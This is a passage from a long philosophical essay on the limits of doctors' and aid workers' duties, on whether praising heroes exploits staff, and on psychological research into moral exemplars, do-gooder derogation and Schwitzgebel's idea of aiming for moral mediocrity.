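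A doctor's duty to treat has limits. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them not to deny treatment because a patient's condition may put them at risk. But they should first take all available steps to reduce the risk, or arrange for the patient to be treated another way. A doctor who has a suitable mask breaches her duty if she refuses to see a patient with tuberculosis. If she has no mask but can get one in ten minutes, she may normally wait.

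Stocks (2023), in *The Nature of Supererogation and its Application in Medical Practice*, draws on long experience as a National Health Service doctor, mainly in general practice. He argues that the successes of modern medicine have obscured what doctors owe their patients as one person to another, and that doctors do not try to define the line between doing their duty and going beyond it in their daily work. Two murals by William Hogarth on a staircase at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London show the Good Samaritan and Christ healing the sick. Stocks thinks that healing is straightforwardly a doctor's work but caring for someone is open-ended, and that it is hard to say where the Samaritan's first aid stops and his continuing care begins.

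The same difficulty arises in Leeds. The doctor must dress a homeless patient's infected foot properly and arrange for someone to check it. She probably has no duty to visit his hostel on her day off. A five-minute phone call at the end of her shift falls between these, and no code of conduct settles whether she must make it. Stocks wants doctors to develop the imagination to see what more they could do for a patient, and the wisdom to judge whether they can do it safely.

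Some doctors have gone much further while doing their ordinary jobs. Stocks mentions two who died of diphtheria after putting their patients before their own protection, and who are commemorated on plaques in Postman's Park, a Victorian memorial garden in London. In 1884 one of them, Samuel Rabbeth of the Royal Free Hospital, used his own mouth to suck out a blockage through a tube in the throat of a child who could not breathe. He had a duty to treat the child, but nobody could have demanded that he do it that way, so a doctor can go beyond her duty while carrying it out.

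The duty is harder to identify when a whole hospital is in danger. On 3 February 2026, South Sudanese government forces bombed MSF's hospital in Lankien. An MSF press release, also titled *South Sudan* (2026), reports that MSF's medical work there and in nearby Pieri stopped, leaving about 250,000 people without health care. Of the 291 staff in the two places, 26 were still missing. A surgeon who obeys an order to leave such a hospital abandons people who need her. If she stays, she may endanger the colleagues who have to come back for her, and if she is killed, she can't treat anyone else. Her contract gives her duties to the team as well as to patients, so the braver choice isn't necessarily the right one.

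### Why aid organisations distrust heroes

Aid workers often dislike being called heroes. In *Should Humanitarians be Heroes?*, Edwards quotes one who said of such praise, "I feel like it's my duty to do it." Staff in a 2019 study of the International Committee of the Red Cross summed up their attitude as "no heroes, no medals, no statues".

Their employers have practical reasons to agree. Someone who wants to be a hero may take risks that help nobody, such as driving down a mined road for supplies that could wait until morning. She may also enjoy the admiration more than the work, and be careless with the dull parts that save most lives, like checking that the vaccines stay cold. Stories about heroes tend to focus on the foreign doctor and leave her patients in the background. Edwards also worries that, although humanitarian law protects aid workers, an organisation that celebrates their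 sacrifice may seem to imply that some of them are bound to die.

MSF has long argued about how much risk its staff should take. In 2013 it closed all its programmes in Somalia after 22 years, during which attackers had killed 16 of its staff. It said that armed groups and civilian leaders were tolerating or supporting the violence. The closure protected staff but left many patients without care, since MSF teams had provided more than 600,000 consultations in Somalia the year before.

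*Saving Lives and Staying Alive*, edited by Michaël Neuman and Fabrice Weissman and published in 2016 by a research centre within MSF, warned that aid organisations were relying too heavily on security rules from headquarters, as if experts could calculate the risk of a journey in advance. This left too little to the judgement of people who knew the place. Weissman also questioned how informative the published counts of attacks on aid workers are.

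Neuman and Weissman weren't asking for martyrs, but a good team leader sometimes has to take a risk that a cautious rule would forbid, and an organisation that is afraid of heroes may train its staff not to take such risks. In Gaza, MSF has both accepted risk and acted cautiously. It has kept hundreds of local staff at work during a war that has killed 17 of their colleagues, and earlier in 2026 it suspended some hospital work there because gunmen were in the building.

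### Heroism as a professional virtue

Edwards thinks aid organisations lose something when they reject heroism altogether. His example is Prue, an intensive care doctor who has often worked for aid agencies. COVID-19 is overwhelming a country where she used to live, and she knows she would be useful there. But she and her sister look after their elderly mother. If Prue goes, the family will lose income and worry about her, and her sister will have to care for their mother alone.

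Edwards begins with a common idea of a hero as someone who freely goes beyond duty, for the right reasons, to achieve something of great moral worth. The sacrifice or risk must also suit the goal, since it is foolish to risk one's life for something trivial. Edwards then replaces "beyond duty" with "beyond ordinary virtue", the level people can reach with ordinary wisdom and effort. On this account, heroes are people who choose well when a great deal is at stake and choosing well is very hard.

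Edwards thinks Annas's account of heroism cannot explain the doctor who travels to an outbreak. His own account can, and it also has the advantage of covering people who decide not to take a dramatic risk. A manager who pulls her mobile clinic out of a village the day before an attack, despite her patients' pleas, could be a hero in his sense.

His argument that aid workers should aim at heroism runs as follows:

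1. A profession has its own ideal, which its members absorb and use to guide their conduct. A good doctor, for example, is compassionate and truthful with patients.
2. The aim of humanitarian work is to save lives, relieve suffering and protect people's dignity, so its central virtue is humanity. This lies somewhere between complete self-absorption and selfless love for everyone.
3. Taking on the role moves the right point on that scale closer to selfless love.
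4. An aid worker who has developed this virtue will volunteer more reliably, and make better decisions in dangerous places, than one who has not.
5. So aid workers should cultivate it, which means being ready to act heroically.

The third step is plausible while someone is in the role, but Prue is at home between missions. She has no patients in the other country, and nobody there is relying on a promise from her. She is also a daughter and a sister, and those roles have their own ideals. Her experience makes her more useful than most volunteers, which is a reason to go, but it doesn't oblige her to, just as a retired lifeboatman doesn't have to put to sea whenever the alarm sounds.

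Edwards says that anyone who could do the virtuous thing but doesn't is always open to blame. This is hard to reconcile with the belief that Prue may stay with her mother, unless staying is what a virtuous person would do. He suggests that blame should be lighter when the standard is hard to meet. His argument gives Prue a better reason to aspire to the virtue than to feel guilty about this particular mission.

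One practical objection Edwards takes seriously is that an aid organisation needs people with the discipline of soldiers, and that someone full of courage and compassion may refuse to leave a village when headquarters tells her to. Edwards replies that aid workers at every level already make dangerous decisions for themselves, including drivers, who have to pick the safest route. He adds that aid workers owe their loyalty to the aim of the work, so they should question a bad order. His reply is right about drivers but less reassuring about evacuations, because someone who disobeys an order usually thinks it is a bad one.

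Edwards answers the charge of vanity by saying that a virtuous person aims at what the virtue is for. A generous woman wants her friend to enjoy the present, and isn't thinking about her own generosity. Similarly, the virtuous aid worker wants the patient to live. This describes the people MSF should want to recruit, and describes them well, but it doesn't show that telling recruits to be heroes would produce such people, since most will hear "hero" in its ordinary sense and think of medals. Edwards admits that nobody has tested whether promoting his ideal would lead to better conduct. MSF could probably teach the same judgement and courage without using the word "hero".

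### Applause during COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, people across Britain stood on their doorsteps on Thursday evenings and clapped for health workers. Many hospitals were short of masks and gowns, but Stocks recalls that staff kept working without trying to decide where their duty ended.

Caitríona Cox (2020) argued in *'Healthcare Heroes'* that calling health workers heroes during the pandemic made it harder to discuss the limits of their duty. She thought they had a limited duty to treat patients, and that society had duties to them in return, such as providing proper equipment. If those limits aren't discussed, a nurse who is afraid to go in may feel that she is failing at something the job requires.

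Shan Mohammed and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in *The "Nurse as Hero" Discourse in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of how the media portrayed nurses. The coverage presented nurses as model citizens and as a necessary sacrifice, and treated being called a hero as a reward. The study can't show whether this coverage led nurses to take more risks, since they also had patients to look after, wages to earn and colleagues they did not want to let down.

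Experiments provide some evidence that the praise affects everyone else. *The Consequences of Heroization for Exploitation* (Matthew Stanley and Aaron Kay, 2024) found that people were more willing to accept the exploitation of workers they saw as heroes. They seemed to assume that heroes would have volunteered for it. The participants were judging other people's working conditions, not running a hospital, so the size of the effect in 2020 is unknown. But it is a mistake to treat one person's free acceptance of a risk as permission for her employer to impose it on the rest of the staff.

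During the pandemic, the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, told its members that they had no binding obligation to provide high-risk services without adequate protection. If the hospital in Leeds runs out of masks again, one of the doctor's colleagues may choose to treat an infectious patient without one. She can admire him for it, and she should help find a safe way to treat the next patient. His choice gives the managers no right to expect the same of her, and they still have a duty to buy the masks.

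## Experiments on how exemplars affect other people

Praising heroic staff may lead managers to expect too much of everyone else. But people who hold up exemplars usually hope that hearing about them will lead others to do more good. Psychologists have tested whether this happens by showing people a film or story about someone's good deed, then giving them a chance to help.

### Seeing someone do good

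The psychologist Jonathan Haidt uses the word "elevation" for the warm, uplifted feeling people get from seeing unexpected kindness or goodness. Some people feel a lump in the throat or tears in their eyes, and many say they want to help others or become better people.

*Elevation, an emotion for prosocial contagion, is experienced more strongly* (Sparks, Fessler and Holbrook, 2019) reports 15 studies with 8,118 participants. Some watched a Thai television advertisement in which a young man gives money to a beggar, feeds a stray dog and helps a street vendor lift her cart. Others watched an equally polished film of a young man doing parkour. In four of the studies, the researchers paid passers-by in Los Angeles cash to take part and let them donate some of it to a children's hospital in a sealed envelope. Those who had watched the advertisement gave $3.25 on average, compared with $2.60 for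 those who had watched the parkour film.

The donations were real and anonymous, so they are better evidence than a stated intention to give. But people made them shortly after the film, and the difference was only 65 cents. Feelings of elevation statistically accounted for nearly all of that difference, while general good mood accounted for about a sixth. This suggests that elevation moves people to give but doesn't prove it, because the researchers controlled which film people saw, not how they felt. The kind film might have raised both elevation and donations by reminding viewers that generosity is normal.

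Viewers who already expected others to be fair and cooperative tended to feel more elevated by the advertisement. Exemplars may therefore have the least effect on cynics, even though cynics might benefit most from believing that such people exist.

*Prosocial modeling* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 88 studies with 25,354 participants. On average, seeing someone act helpfully increased people's own helping by 0.45 standard deviations. If helping follows a bell curve, the average person who has seen a good example helps more than about 67 percent of people who haven't. The corresponding figure for the Los Angeles donations is 62 percent. The true average effect may be smaller, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, a problem Jung and colleagues discuss.

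People who saw others help went on to help in new ways and to help different people, according to UT Austin's summary of the research, *Cooperation Can Be Contagious Particularly When People See the Benefit for Others*. For example, someone who had read about a passer-by helping a stranger who had fallen might later give more to charity. This fits Grigoletto's suggestion that an admirer can draw a general lesson from an exemplar instead of copying the act, which is encouraging for people who admire Wilberforce but cannot legislate as he did.

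The effect was larger when the helpful person received a reward, but many of the exemplars people most admire received none. Jane Haining, for example, died in Auschwitz. Her story might still move people more than a story about someone who wins a prize for kindness, but the meta-analysis gives no reason to assume so. The effect also faded with time, according to an article in Mindful based on an interview with Jung.

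Repeated exposure may not stop the effects of exemplars from fading. When 227 adults watched videos of either exceptional kindness or nature over eleven days, the kindness videos had no direct effect on their intentions to help, their willingness to share knowledge at work or their wellbeing. But those who felt more elevated reported stronger intentions to help. Children may also respond differently from adults. In New Zealand, 182 children aged about six to eight watched a clip of either kindness or impressive talent, and the two groups were equally helpful afterwards.

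### Ordinary exemplars and extraordinary ones

A teacher deciding whether to use Mother Teresa or a pupil's aunt as a moral example needs to know which would do more good. The answer might depend on attainability, which is how little effort or sacrifice it would take to copy what the exemplar did, and relatability, which is how similar the exemplar is to the audience.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2017) first tested attainability in *Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars*. They collected five true accounts of volunteering by Korean students and changed only the number of hours. To choose the hours, they asked 35 other students how much time they could give. On average, these students said they could give about four hours a week without hesitation and between seven and eight at most. The researchers therefore set the easy stories at three hours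 a week or less and the hard ones at nine or more. For example, a student tutored disadvantaged children for an hour a week in one easy story and for about fifteen in a hard one.

They then randomly divided 59 undergraduates into three groups, who read easy stories, hard stories or ordinary news reports. Six weeks later, 54 of them reported how much they had volunteered in the past month, and the researchers checked whether the organisations the students named existed. Readers of the easy stories had increased their volunteering by 0.73 standard deviations more than readers of the news. Readers of the hard stories did not clearly differ from readers of the news.

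The direct comparison doesn't clearly show that easy stories work better than hard ones. The easy stories did better by 0.65 standard deviations, but with only 18 people in one group and 17 in the other, this could easily be chance (p = 0.17). A separate analysis of whether people volunteered at all did favour the easy stories. The comparison with the news group is also uncertain, because everyone who read about volunteers then wrote a letter urging friends to volunteer, and the news group did not. Writing the letter may have persuaded some of the writers.

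The second experiment involved 107 pupils aged 14 at a middle school in Seoul. For eight weeks, two classes discussed the good deeds of people they knew, such as relatives, friends and teachers, while two other classes discussed figures like Mother Teresa, Martin Luther King Jr. and Cardinal Stephen Kim Sou-hwan, who campaigned for democracy in Korea. By the end, the pupils who had discussed people they knew were volunteering more often than the others. However, they did not have stronger intentions to volunteer, and the two groups did not clearly differ in their work for charities.

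This classroom experiment was closer to ordinary moral education than a laboratory study, and it lasted longer than most experiments. But the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, so one popular pupil who started volunteering and brought friends along could have changed a class's result. Every class had exemplars, so the results can't show whether the famous figures discouraged anyone. They also can't show whether a pupil's aunt is a more effective exemplar than Mother Teresa because she is easier to copy or because she is more like the pupil.

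### Separating similarity from sacrifice

Han, Workman and colleagues set out to separate the two in *Which moral exemplars inspire prosociality?*, though their first study still combined them. One hundred students at Calvin University in Michigan read about either a recent graduate of the university or a famous campaigner, Rosa Parks or Nelson Mandela. One graduate had started a charity and another had taken a job in a poorer school district, both for less money than they could have earned elsewhere. Students rated how inspired they felt on a nine-point scale, averaging 5.88 for the graduates and 5.20 for the campaigners.

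That is a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. If we picked one reader from each group at random, the reader of the graduate's story would be more inspired about 62 percent of the time. But the graduates differed from Mandela and Parks in other ways too. Women read about a female graduate or Mandela, and men read about a male graduate or Parks, so only the graduates shared the reader's sex. Most American students have also heard about Parks many times, and a fresh story may simply be more interesting.

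For the later studies, the researchers wrote 130 short stories. They wrote four versions of each of 26 situations, changing who the exemplar was and how much he or she gave up, then added 26 stories about non-moral achievements. In one situation, a restaurant worker's brother has died and nobody will cover her shift. In one version, Albert, a 21-year-old American graduate, works a double shift to help her. In another, he also covers her shifts for two weeks. In the other two, the helper is Anya, a 65-year-old who has retired from a Russian bottling plant.

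The researchers recruited 401 online workers and 218 students at the University of Alabama. Each person read 26 stories of a single type. Before and after reading, they reported how many hours they planned to volunteer over the next month and how much of a small payment they would give to charity. The table shows the average increase in planned hours.

| Stories | Online workers | Students |
|---|---|---|
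| Similar person, smaller sacrifice | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Similar person, larger sacrifice | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Different person, smaller sacrifice | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Different person, larger sacrifice | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Achievements that weren't moral | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Planned volunteering rose most among people who read about unfamiliar exemplars making larger sacrifices, though these readers were expected to be hardest to inspire. People's answers varied so much that the differences may be due to chance, so they don't show that remote exemplars work better. But they don't support the advice to choose familiar ones either. The type of story also made no clear difference to donations.

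Han and colleagues nevertheless conclude that relatability matters more than attainability. They base this on a path analysis, which estimates how strongly each step in a proposed chain of causes is linked to the next. Readers who saw the exemplar's background as more like their own felt more elevated, and those who felt more elevated increased their planned volunteering more. Students who felt more elevated also increased their planned donations more. Seeing the act as easier did not show this pattern in either group. Among the online workers, stories about smaller sacrifices were less elevating.

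This is a reasonable clue about what makes a story moving, but it is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups. A warm and sociable person might both see herself in almost anyone and be readier to volunteer, without either causing the other. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments may not have tested attainability well, because even the larger sacrifices were moderate, such as giving $1,000 to a homeless person.

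The results still change how we should interpret the Korean experiments. The peers in the Seoul school may have inspired pupils because they were familiar, not because their good deeds were easy to copy. The experiment with undergraduates did vary only the effort, but every volunteer in its stories was a Korean student like the readers, so it provides little evidence about whether an easy act by a stranger would inspire anyone.

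Han and Dawson, in *Relatable and Attainable Moral Exemplars as Sources for Moral Elevation and Pleasantness*, reanalysed the American data using each person's response to each story. They concluded that people felt more elevated by exemplars they found relatable, and that this link was stronger when the act seemed easy to copy. Attainability made no clear difference by itself. This pattern would explain why effort mattered in the experiment with Korean undergraduates, since all the exemplars there were relatable. But their estimate for relatability was too imprecise to rule out there being no effect, and they analysed only feelings. Han and Dawson also write that people who read relatable stories had become more helpful than those who read unrelatable ones, although the original experiments found no clear difference.

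A further analysis suggests that a story's effect depends on what people do with it. In *Considerations for Effective Use of Moral Exemplars in Education*, Han and Graham combined five data sets from the Korean and American research. Across the groups, twelve of the changes in helping were positive and ten were negative. Relatable or attainable exemplars did better than remote ones when people had discussed or written about them, but worse when people had only read the stories.

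This is plausible, because a pupil who has to explain why she admires her aunt may start to think about what she could do herself. But the people who discussed or wrote about exemplars were all Korean and reported actual volunteering weeks later, while those who only read about them were American and said how much they would donate that day. Any of these differences could explain the result, which was small.

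### Resentment towards people who do better

People sometimes dislike those who behave better than they do, a reaction psychologists call do-gooder derogation. In one experiment from *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Benoît Monin and colleagues, 2008), participants who had gone along with a racist task disliked someone who refused to do it, but people who had only observed the task did not. The resentment disappeared if participants had first written about a trait or value that was important to them.

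This helps explain why the same exemplar can inspire one person and annoy another. Viewers of the Thai advertisement hadn't recently refused to help a street vendor, so the young man's kindness gave them no reason to feel criticized. The doctor in Leeds may find it harder to hear about her former colleague at MSF, particularly if she once considered applying and decided against it. A hospital porter who has never faced that choice might enjoy the story.

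In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012), Julia Minson and Monin studied a more everyday case. They asked meat eaters to write down words they associated with vegetarians, and 47 percent gave negative ones. People's words were more negative the more they expected vegetarians to feel morally superior. In a second study, meat eaters rated vegetarians either before or after considering what vegetarians would think of their morals. Those who considered this first gave lower ratings. Because the researchers varied the order, this is good evidence that expecting to be judged causes some of the hostility.

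The 47 percent figure may overstate participants' dislike of vegetarians. Someone can write "preachy" next to "healthy" without disliking vegetarians much, and the participants were describing a group rather than a person they knew. The studies also measured opinions rather than behaviour, and a man who finds his vegetarian sister irritating might still eat less meat because of her.

In *Too Good to Be Liked?*, Lea Boileau and colleagues (2021) found that participants liked an extremely helpful person less than an ordinary one. They liked her even less when the situation encouraged them to compare themselves with her, or when she showed off about her good deeds. Modesty may therefore make an exemplar easier to like, but the experiments did not show that it makes other people more helpful.

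Great generosity may also earn little more admiration than moderate generosity. In *It Pays to Be Nice, but Not Really Nice* (2015), Nadav Klein and colleagues asked 1,240 people in seven countries to judge someone who gave various amounts of money to a stranger. People judged very selfish givers much more harshly than slightly selfish ones, but thought about equally well of very generous and fairly generous ones. The pattern was broadly similar across countries. If it also holds outside experiments, a doctor who gives away half her salary may get little more credit from her colleagues than one who gives a tenth.

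Andrés Montealegre and colleagues, in *Does Maximizing Good Make People Look Bad?*, found that people thought less well of donors who deliberated about cost-effectiveness than of donors moved by empathy. This is awkward for effective altruists who want to serve as examples, since careful deliberation is what they most want others to copy. The finding doesn't count against deliberating, because a malaria net protects a child just as well whichever way the donor decided to give it.

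The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that people resent do-gooders partly because they want to be about as good as their peers, and do-gooders raise the standard. His explanation is compatible with two others, that people fear reproach and that they dislike show-offs. If those are also right, an exemplar's manner matters as well as her sacrifices, so people may resent a reproachful exemplar like Gandhi more than the wartime rescuers, who seldom blamed anyone.

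### Why inspiration doesn't settle duty

None of these experiments asked people to do anything close to what famous exemplars have done. Han and colleagues mention Zell Kravinsky, an American who gave a kidney to a stranger and nearly all of his $45 million fortune to public health, but their participants decided what to do with a couple of dollars and said how much they planned to volunteer. If people give a few cents more after reading about Albert's double shift, we still know little about whether a biography could persuade a surgeon to spend a year in South Sudan. The Korean researchers followed people for weeks, but relied mainly on participants' self-reports.

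Even a large and lasting effect would not show that people have a duty to do what inspires them. Students found the graduates more inspiring than Rosa Parks, but that doesn't mean they have a duty to take badly paid jobs, or that they have no duty to risk arrest for a just cause. Resentment also doesn't show that a demand is excessive. If a lecture on Singer's argument made people so angry that they gave less, that would be a good reason not to give the lecture, but his conclusion could still be true.

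Experiments would be more relevant to duty if they tested Urmson's worry that people would give up on a moral code that was too demanding. Researchers would have to tell one group that a large sacrifice is required and another that it is admirable but optional, then see which group was more likely to keep ordinary promises and pay debts. In the experiments described here, participants were told what someone had done but not that they had to do the same, so the results don't test Urmson's prediction or Carbonell's claim that learning about saints can create new duties.

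These experiments are more useful to someone deciding which exemplars to present to others. If the hospital in Leeds wants more volunteers for a homeless hostel, it could ask a nurse who already helps there one evening a month to talk to the staff. She could describe the dull evenings as well as the good ones, avoid reproaching anyone, and let her colleagues discuss what they could manage. The evidence for each part of this plan is modest, but it would take little time or money to try.

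The nurse can show her colleagues how to spend an evening well, but it would be a pity if people heard only about exemplars like her, because they wouldn't learn how much a person can do in a lifetime. The Korean researchers suggest introducing ordinary exemplars first and extraordinary ones once people have started to help, though they did not test that order. A nurse who has volunteered at the hostel for a year might find Farmer's life less intimidating than she would have before.

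## Taking one's peers as the standard

The nurse's colleagues may admire Farmer, but they are more likely to compare themselves with one another. If nobody else on the ward helps at the hostel, most of them will feel they are doing well enough. In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, Schwitzgebel (2018) argues that most people notice how their peers behave and try to be about as morally good, neither among the best nor the worst. He thinks this is somewhat bad, but not terrible.

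If he is right, peers are a serious rival to exemplars in setting the standard people follow. The doctor in Leeds might spend years thinking about Singer and Wolf while the other consultants' habits determined what she did.

### Following the crowd

Visitors to Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park used to steal about a ton of fossilised wood a month. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues put different signs at the start of the paths. Where the sign read that many past visitors had removed wood, 8 percent of people took some, compared with 1.7 percent where it was a request not to remove any.

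This looks like people copying their peers, but Schwitzgebel admits it falls well short of proving his claim. Even beside the sign where theft was most common, 92 percent of visitors took nothing, so most of them may have been following a fixed rule against theft. Those who took wood may have inferred from the sign that taking it wasn't very wrong, rather than accepting that it was wrong and settling for being no worse than other people.

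Later reviews have weakened this kind of evidence. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 trials of messages telling people how others behave, or what others approve of, in matters such as diet and vaccination. The messages had a small average effect, but it disappeared once the researchers corrected for journals' preference for positive results.

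In *Social Norms and Charitable Giving*, Chapman, Spence and colleagues (2026) examined data from about 100,000 people in 22 countries and found a correlation of 0.18 between social norms and giving, which means that norms account for about 3 percent of the variation in how much people give. The link was stronger when the norm came from friends and family, as Schwitzgebel would expect. It was weaker for what other people do than for what they approve of, which he would not expect. The link also appeared only in published studies and in studies whose plans were not registered in advance, so the true link may be smaller.

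One experiment suggests that people don't need to follow their peers when deciding how much to give. In *Thinking of norms—or being told what they are*, Sabato (2025) found that participants asked to think about what a person ought to give donated more than those asked to think about what most people give.

These results are stronger evidence against the effectiveness of leaflets than against Schwitzgebel's claim, because a sentence on a leaflet is a much weaker influence than ten years of working beside the same people. But they still leave his claim with less support than it seemed to have in 2018.

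### Relaxing after a good deed

Schwitzgebel also relied on research into moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good. Someone who aims for the middle would relax in this way after getting ahead. In an experiment by Nina Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong, people who had chosen products from an environmentally friendly online shop were then less generous and more willing to lie for money than people who had used an ordinary shop.

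This research has held up badly. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) repeated a random selection of such experiments online, usually with two and a half times as many participants. Licensing had appeared in 73 percent of the original findings but in only 8 percent of the repeats. In 20 percent of the repeats, people behaved better after a good deed. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated a famous experiment in which, after a chance to pick an outstanding woman or black applicant for one job, people were more willing to favour a man or a white person for another. Among its 932 participants, the effect almost disappeared for race and reversed for gender.

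Moral licensing may still occur when other people are watching. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) compared 115 experiments. After they corrected for publication bias, people who knew others could see them behaved about half a standard deviation worse following a good deed, while people acting in private behaved no worse. The experiments also differed in other ways, so being watched may not be the cause. If it is, people are probably doing only what they need to keep a decent reputation, since someone who simply wanted to be average would also relax in private.

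### Ethics professors and cheeseburgers

Schwitzgebel and his colleague Joshua Rust spent years comparing ethics professors' behavior with that of other professors, and on most of their nineteen main measures they detected no difference. According to an essay from the Prindle Institute (2026), it seems that people who examine right and wrong for a living ought to be better than average. The measures included whether the professors voted, answered students' emails, kept in touch with their mothers and stole library books.

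In a 2009 survey of American professors, 60 percent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 percent of the ethicists reported eating such meat at their last evening meal, about the same as the other professors surveyed. Schwitzgebel imagines Max, an ethicist who tells his class that he is convinced eating meat is wrong, rebuts each objection and then goes to the cafeteria for a cheeseburger. Max has discovered that he and his peers are worse than he thought, but he is still no worse than they are, so he sees no need to change.

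Other explanations fit equally well. Moral argument may have little effect on anyone's habits, or ethics may attract people who need arguments to behave as well as others do without them. Schönegger and Wagner ran a similar survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries for *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2019). Ethicists again behaved no better overall than other professors, but they reported eating less meat. Schwitzgebel could reply that ethicists who eat less meat allow themselves to be worse in other ways, but that reply depends on moral licensing.

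### Thinking one is above average

At a conference dinner, a famous ethicist told Schwitzgebel that he was aiming for a moral B+. Many people would probably say the same, since most think they are more honest and fair than average. This is a difficulty for Schwitzgebel's claim that people aim only to be average. If that were their aim, those who thought they were already above average could save effort by behaving worse.

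Schwitzgebel answers that we should look at what people do, not what they say. A student who gets a C+ and doesn't work any harder was only hoping for a B+. This is fair, but it also counts against him. A student who gets an A and keeps working just as hard isn't aiming for a B+. Similarly, a person who believes she is better than her colleagues and carries on as before isn't aiming for the middle. Schwitzgebel says we should judge her by true moral standards, not her own flattering ones, but she can only set her aim by where she thinks she stands.

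The fact that most people are fairly average also proves little, since many would be average whatever they aimed for. A real test would have to change how some of a group's members behave over several months and measure whether the others follow. Until someone runs one, his claim is a plausible guess about many people and a less certain one about most.

### What people give

The average person's charitable giving can fall far short of an exemplar's. The Charities Aid Foundation's 2025 survey of about a hundred countries found that people gave about 1 percent of their income, and closer to 0.7 percent in rich countries. Americans give about 2 percent of their after-tax income, a share that has changed little in decades. Large donors pull these averages up, and only about half of American households gave anything in 2018, so the typical household gave much less than the average.

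The table applies these rates to the doctor in Leeds, who earns £110,000 and takes home £66,000. It also includes the shares that Law and colleagues' participants reported and the lowest estimate of what Wilberforce gave before he married.

| Whose rate she follows | Share of income | Her annual gift |
|---|---|---|
| Average across countries | 1% | £1,100 |
| Average American | 2% after tax | £1,320 |
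| Law and colleagues' comparison group | 3.7% | £4,070 |
| People who gave an organ to a stranger | 10.5% | £11,550 |
| Effective altruists | 15.6% | £17,160 |
| Wilberforce as a young man | 25% | £27,500 |

The comparison group's figure is probably higher than what people typically give, because people often overstate their giving and volunteers for a study of altruism may be unusually generous. Even so, the doctor would have to give nearly three times as much as that group to match the organ donors.

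If she gave at the American rate, she would give £1,320, which happens to be exactly what Murphy's fair-share limit required in the earlier calculation. She still might not meet his requirement, because all of that £1,320 would go to ending severe poverty, while most American donations stay in the United States and support churches, universities and other causes.

### Whether it is unfair to expect more

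People content to be average can say it would be unfair to blame them for refusing sacrifices their peers also refuse. If the other consultants give 2 percent, why should the doctor give 10? This sounds like Murphy's view, but he limits each person's duty to what they would owe if everyone did their part, and average conduct may fall well below that.

Schwitzgebel has two replies. First, some acts are wrong however many people do them. An insurance clerk who delays a sick customer's claim on a flimsy pretext, betting that she won't sue, acts wrongly even if everyone in his office does the same. It may be unfair to blame him more than his colleagues, but he still deserves some blame. Second, people trade their faults off against their virtues, and this reasoning sounds absurd when they say it aloud. For example, nobody thinks it is fine to insult a cashier because they are helping to clean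 up a river that afternoon.

The fairness defence works better for burdens that people have agreed to share. If two of six doctors refuse to work weekends, the other four can reasonably object to covering every weekend shift. But their complaint is against the two who refused, and it doesn't entitle them to treat their own patients carelessly.

Schwitzgebel considers three other defences:

- Some people say they never wanted to be saints, and may cite Wolf. He answers that there is plenty of room between sainthood and the average. Most people could be more reliable, less grumpy and somewhat more generous without giving up anything they care about deeply.
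- Others persuade themselves that what they want to do is also best for everyone. He is tempted to think that his work trips make him a better father because he comes home with stories. He also admits that the money for a family holiday in Paris could probably have saved a few lives.
- A third group say that trying harder would backfire. This may be true of a homeless mother who has barely kept her family together through the winter, but he doubts that it is true of most people.

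These replies are persuasive about broken promises, rudeness and prejudice, because those breach duties that most people accept, but they are less persuasive about charity. Someone who thinks large donations are supererogatory can agree that she should answer her emails and still deny that she deserves blame for giving only 2 percent. To show that she deserves blame, Schwitzgebel would need an argument like Singer's.

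### Keeping the standard low

In a later essay, *The Collusion Toward Moral Mediocrity*, Schwitzgebel argues that people who want to be morally average have a reason to discourage their peers from improving. He compares them to students whose teacher marks on a curve. If everyone does badly, the teacher still has to give some good grades, but one brilliant paper makes the others look worse. Similarly, if one consultant starts giving away 15 percent of her salary, her colleagues must give more, justify not doing so, or think a little less of themselves, unless they take the easier option of deciding that she is showing off.

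He doesn't think people plan this or need to agree to it, so "collusion" is slightly misleading. Each person is comfortable flying, eating factory-farmed meat or slacking at work as long as everyone else seems to be doing it too.

The theory predicts that people will resent only their peers, not strangers from other cultures or established moral heroes. It also predicts that they will resent only sacrifices they might be expected to make themselves. A man who is terrified of flying, for example, has no reason to mind when a friend gives it up for the climate.

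Monin's experiment on do-gooder derogation fits the second prediction, since the people who disliked the rebel were those who had gone along with the racist task. But they may have disliked the rebel because they felt accused. To test this, researchers could compare how people react to a generous colleague who clearly judges nobody and to one who reproaches others. If people resent only the one who reproaches others, they fear reproach more than a higher standard.

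If the theory is true, it also gives reason for hope, because people who judge themselves by their peers will improve when enough of their peers do. The first consultant in a department to give away a tenth of her salary may annoy her colleagues, but once five have done it, giving that much may seem normal.

### Comparing ourselves with better and worse people

Kant distrusted moral comparisons with other people, whether better or worse. Dean (2012) explains in *A Plausible Kantian Argument Against Moralism* that Kant thought our wish to feel superior corrupts these comparisons. Given the choice, people compare themselves with "the worst and not the best". If they can't avoid noticing someone better, they look for a fault in that person. Kant thought we should instead measure ourselves against the moral law and treat good people as proof that we can obey it.

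He even thought it harmful to search for flaws in the life of Socrates, because finding them makes us more comfortable with our own. That is sensible advice for someone who is relieved to read about Wilberforce's opium use, but bad advice when an exemplar has hurt people. Jean Vanier, for example, abused women, and they needed someone to look for his faults.

In *Minding the Gap* (2019), the philosopher Karen Stohr takes Kant's warning seriously but thinks he overstated it. According to *The Role of Positive and Negative Moral Comparisons in Aspirational Projects* (Crockett, 2023), Stohr argues that exemplars help people imagine living by different ideals, and that distant exemplars are safer than close ones. For example, a man can learn about courage from Martin Luther King Jr. without feeling the envy that a braver friend might provoke.

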